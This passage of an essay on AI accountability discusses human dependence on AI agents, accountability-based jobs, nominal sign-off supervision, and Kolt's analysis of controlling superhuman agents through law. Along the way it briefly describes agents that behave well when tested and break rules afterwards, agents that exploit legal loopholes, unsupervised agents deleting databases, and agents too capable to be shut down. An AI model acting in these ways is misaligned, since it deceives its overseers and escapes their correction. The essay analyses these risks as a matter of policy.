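A careful hospital can't fully protect itself either. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that they think machines will soon take over. If hardly anyone trains as a scheduler, the hospital may be unable to staff its fallback even if it has the money.

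Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out resistance, though people have often organised against disruptive technologies. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. He also doubts that the loss of human influence would be "global and permanent", because Europe, China and the United States have different institutions and are already treating AI differently.

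His examples show that people resist, but they don't show that resistance will work, and the Luddites lost. The writers won some limits on AI because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early. Jedlička's good reply is that people act on what they expect, as when a rumour causes a run on a sound bank. If enough people expect to lose their bargaining power, they may use it while they still have it.

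The comparison with oil states is also inconclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a change in where a government gets its money. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to write laws and patrol streets, whereas AI might replace these officials as well as the taxpayers.

Unlike the technical limits, dependence gets worse as machines improve. A hospital can easily manage without a mediocre agent, but it may have organised everything around an excellent one. This dependence could change, since institutions have some choice about it. The hospital could run its operating theatres without the agent for one week a year. If it couldn't get through the week, the board would know that it couldn't in practice use its right to dismiss the agent.

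### Jobs for people who answer for machines

Some people expect accountability to protect human jobs. In *To avoid being replaced by LLMs, do what they can't*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that executives trust engineers because engineers might lose a bonus, a promotion or their job if they get things wrong. A large language model (LLM) has nothing to lose, so executives can trust it only on its track record, which takes longer to build. He predicts that even when models have replaced almost every engineer, each company will keep at least one to turn the models' plans into commitments that managers can rely on. In *Leaders trust people, not AI, to be accountable*, Lui expects the same in every department.

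This would be little comfort to most engineers, because if one person can answer for work that used to take 50, the need for someone accountable saves only one of those jobs. Goedecke thinks that good enough models might eventually replace that person too, so even he does not treat the limit as permanent.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, are more optimistic. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that the team will answer for. AI has greatly reduced the work of building, but people still need to understand the system deeply to do the other two, and gaining that understanding takes time. They think the future engineer will be like a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the heavy lifting.

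Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. After the Industrial Revolution, many factory workers moved from manual work to supervising machines, and the essay predicts a similar change in intellectual work. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, questions the comparison. When machines took over physical work, people could move to intellectual work, but it is unclear where they would go once machines do intellectual work too.

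Narayanan and Kapoor answer in part that societies can choose to keep people accountable through norms and laws, even if machines no longer need human help. This is reasonable, but it makes the jobs depend on a political choice. It also matters whether the law requires real supervision or only a name on a form.

They recognise this danger and concede in their essay that a person who must approve every decision a machine makes will usually become a rubber stamp or lose out to a cheaper, less safe arrangement. They prefer methods that need less constant attention, such as audits, monitoring, strict limits on what a system can access, and automatic shutdown when something goes wrong. But a company can cut back on those too.

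Suppose proper supervision costs a company £2 million a year more than paying one person to sign for its agents, and prevents £3 million of harm a year. If the company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it will choose supervision. If victims recover only a third of their losses, supervision saves the company £1 million in compensation, so it will pay someone to sign instead. Competitors that supervise their agents properly then have higher costs and may have to do the same.

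Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will mostly prevent this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They point to driverless cars, where Waymo has been more careful and more successful than Uber or Cruise. But crashes are easy to see, and California could take away Cruise's permit. A company whose agent quietly refuses valid insurance claims may profit from those mistakes for years.

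The person who signs may also be treated unfairly. *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026) warns engineers that the scapegoat is usually someone near the bottom of an organisation. Its example is James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over the company's cheating on emissions tests. But blame in that case did not fall only on engineers, since Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager, received a longer sentence. Still, an engineer who signs for code she had no time to read is in much the same position as the theatre manager with 36 seconds per booking.

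So far there is little sign of companies replacing software engineers in large numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor collect several pieces of evidence:

- Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that file notices of mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none said yes. By late May 2026 one had done so, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 workers.
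- Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of software engineers in the United States was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than they estimate it would have without AI.
- A study of 100,000 developers found that AI agents increased the amount of code they wrote eightfold, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%.

The layoff notices are weak evidence because companies report their own reasons and can also shrink their workforces by hiring fewer people, which the notices don't show. The Federal Reserve study suggests some of this reduced hiring is happening, although its method misses engineers who left to work for themselves. The gap between code and releases fits the view that people are still the bottleneck. It doesn't show that accountability is the reason, since deciding what to build and fixing bad code also take time.

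These figures don't show whether the people who remain are really supervising the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the cases reported in the news of unsupervised agents deleting company databases as rare exceptions. But they say that nobody has good data on how often people use AI for high-stakes work without proper supervision, and they call this one of the most critical gaps in the evidence.

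### Agents more capable than the people enforcing the law

A supervisor is useful only if she can stop the machine. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, considers AI agents that generally outperform people at intellectual and economically valuable tasks. He does not predict when they will exist, but he sees three obstacles to controlling them through penalties such as confiscating their assets or shutting them down:

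- Developers and users may not want to build in penalties that could cost them money.
- People may be unable to disable an agent that is more capable than they are.
- The agent's motives may be so different from those of people or companies that the threat does not deter it.

Because of these obstacles, Kolt looks for a way to make agents obey the law without threats. He turns to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished people who obey a rule only to avoid punishment from those who take an "internal point of view" and use the rule as a standard for judging their own and others' conduct. A driver of the second kind stops at a red light even when the road is empty and nobody is watching.

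An agent with this attitude might also respect the purpose of a law instead of hunting for loopholes. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI system all the world's financial information and laws and telling it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects the system to find tricks nobody intended to allow, some too complicated for humans to notice.

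Nobody yet knows whether an agent that follows the law can be built, and it would be hard to check that a given agent does. AI agents can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently, so an agent could follow the law during tests and break it afterwards in ways that people can't detect. Kolt suggests using AI systems to test one another, but then the forum would again depend on the machines it is supposed to judge.

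Obeying existing law might not be enough either. Legislators wrote it for people and human organisations, and it relies on ideas such as a "reasonable person" and a "guilty mind". Billions of agents could each make small, lawful decisions that together do serious damage.

Machines are also starting to help write the rules. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written. Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models, a document that guides their behaviour, credits several Claude models as contributors. If agents come to write much of the law, their laws may favour the agents or change too quickly for people to know what they are. Kolt, like Kulveit and colleagues, worries that people could then lose the ability to take part in their own legal system.

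Machines that enforce the law could cause a different problem by catching every offence. Human police miss or overlook many minor violations, which leaves room for people to resist unjust laws. Kolt, citing Lazar, warns that perfect enforcement could make civil disobedience impossible.

Courts have been trying to control powerful actors such as companies and governments for centuries, and Kolt calls the results mixed. A court has no army, but it can bind a government if enough officials and soldiers treat its rulings as binding. Hart thought officials above all had to take the internal point of view, because ordinary citizens can obey the law for any reason. If a government ignores a court, its own staff may refuse to help. In a group of identical agents, there might be none that would refuse, unless their designers had succeeded in giving them all respect for the law.

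Even that success would not make the agents fully accountable. If they obeyed a court that could not stop them, they would be law-abiding, and they might explain themselves whenever the court asked. But the court could impose only the consequences they were willing to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor would try to avoid this situation by keeping capable systems from acquiring that much power, which requires denying machines some roles they could perform well.

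### Which limits could change

| Limit | Kind | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can be their own forum | Conceptual | Nothing, but the same is true of people |
| A penalty cannot deter something that has nothing to lose | Conceptual | Nothing, though engineers or legislators could give a machine something to lose |
| Machines report their own reasons unreliably | Technical | Better training and better tests |
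| Whoever controls a machine can remove its motive to avoid a penalty | Technical | A machine that nobody can edit, which nobody could correct either |
| A machine has no legal standing as a defendant | Legal | Legislation |
| A human must answer for a machine's work | Legal | Legislation, or employers who reduce the job to a signature |
| Only an equal may hold authority over citizens | Political | A constitutional change, though people would still dispute its legitimacy |
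| A forum cannot credibly threaten to dismiss what it cannot replace | Political | Keeping alternatives ready; the limit gets tighter as dependence grows |
| Human enforcers cannot impose penalties on an agent they cannot stop | Technical | Reliable ways to stop the agent, or a political decision not to give it that much power |
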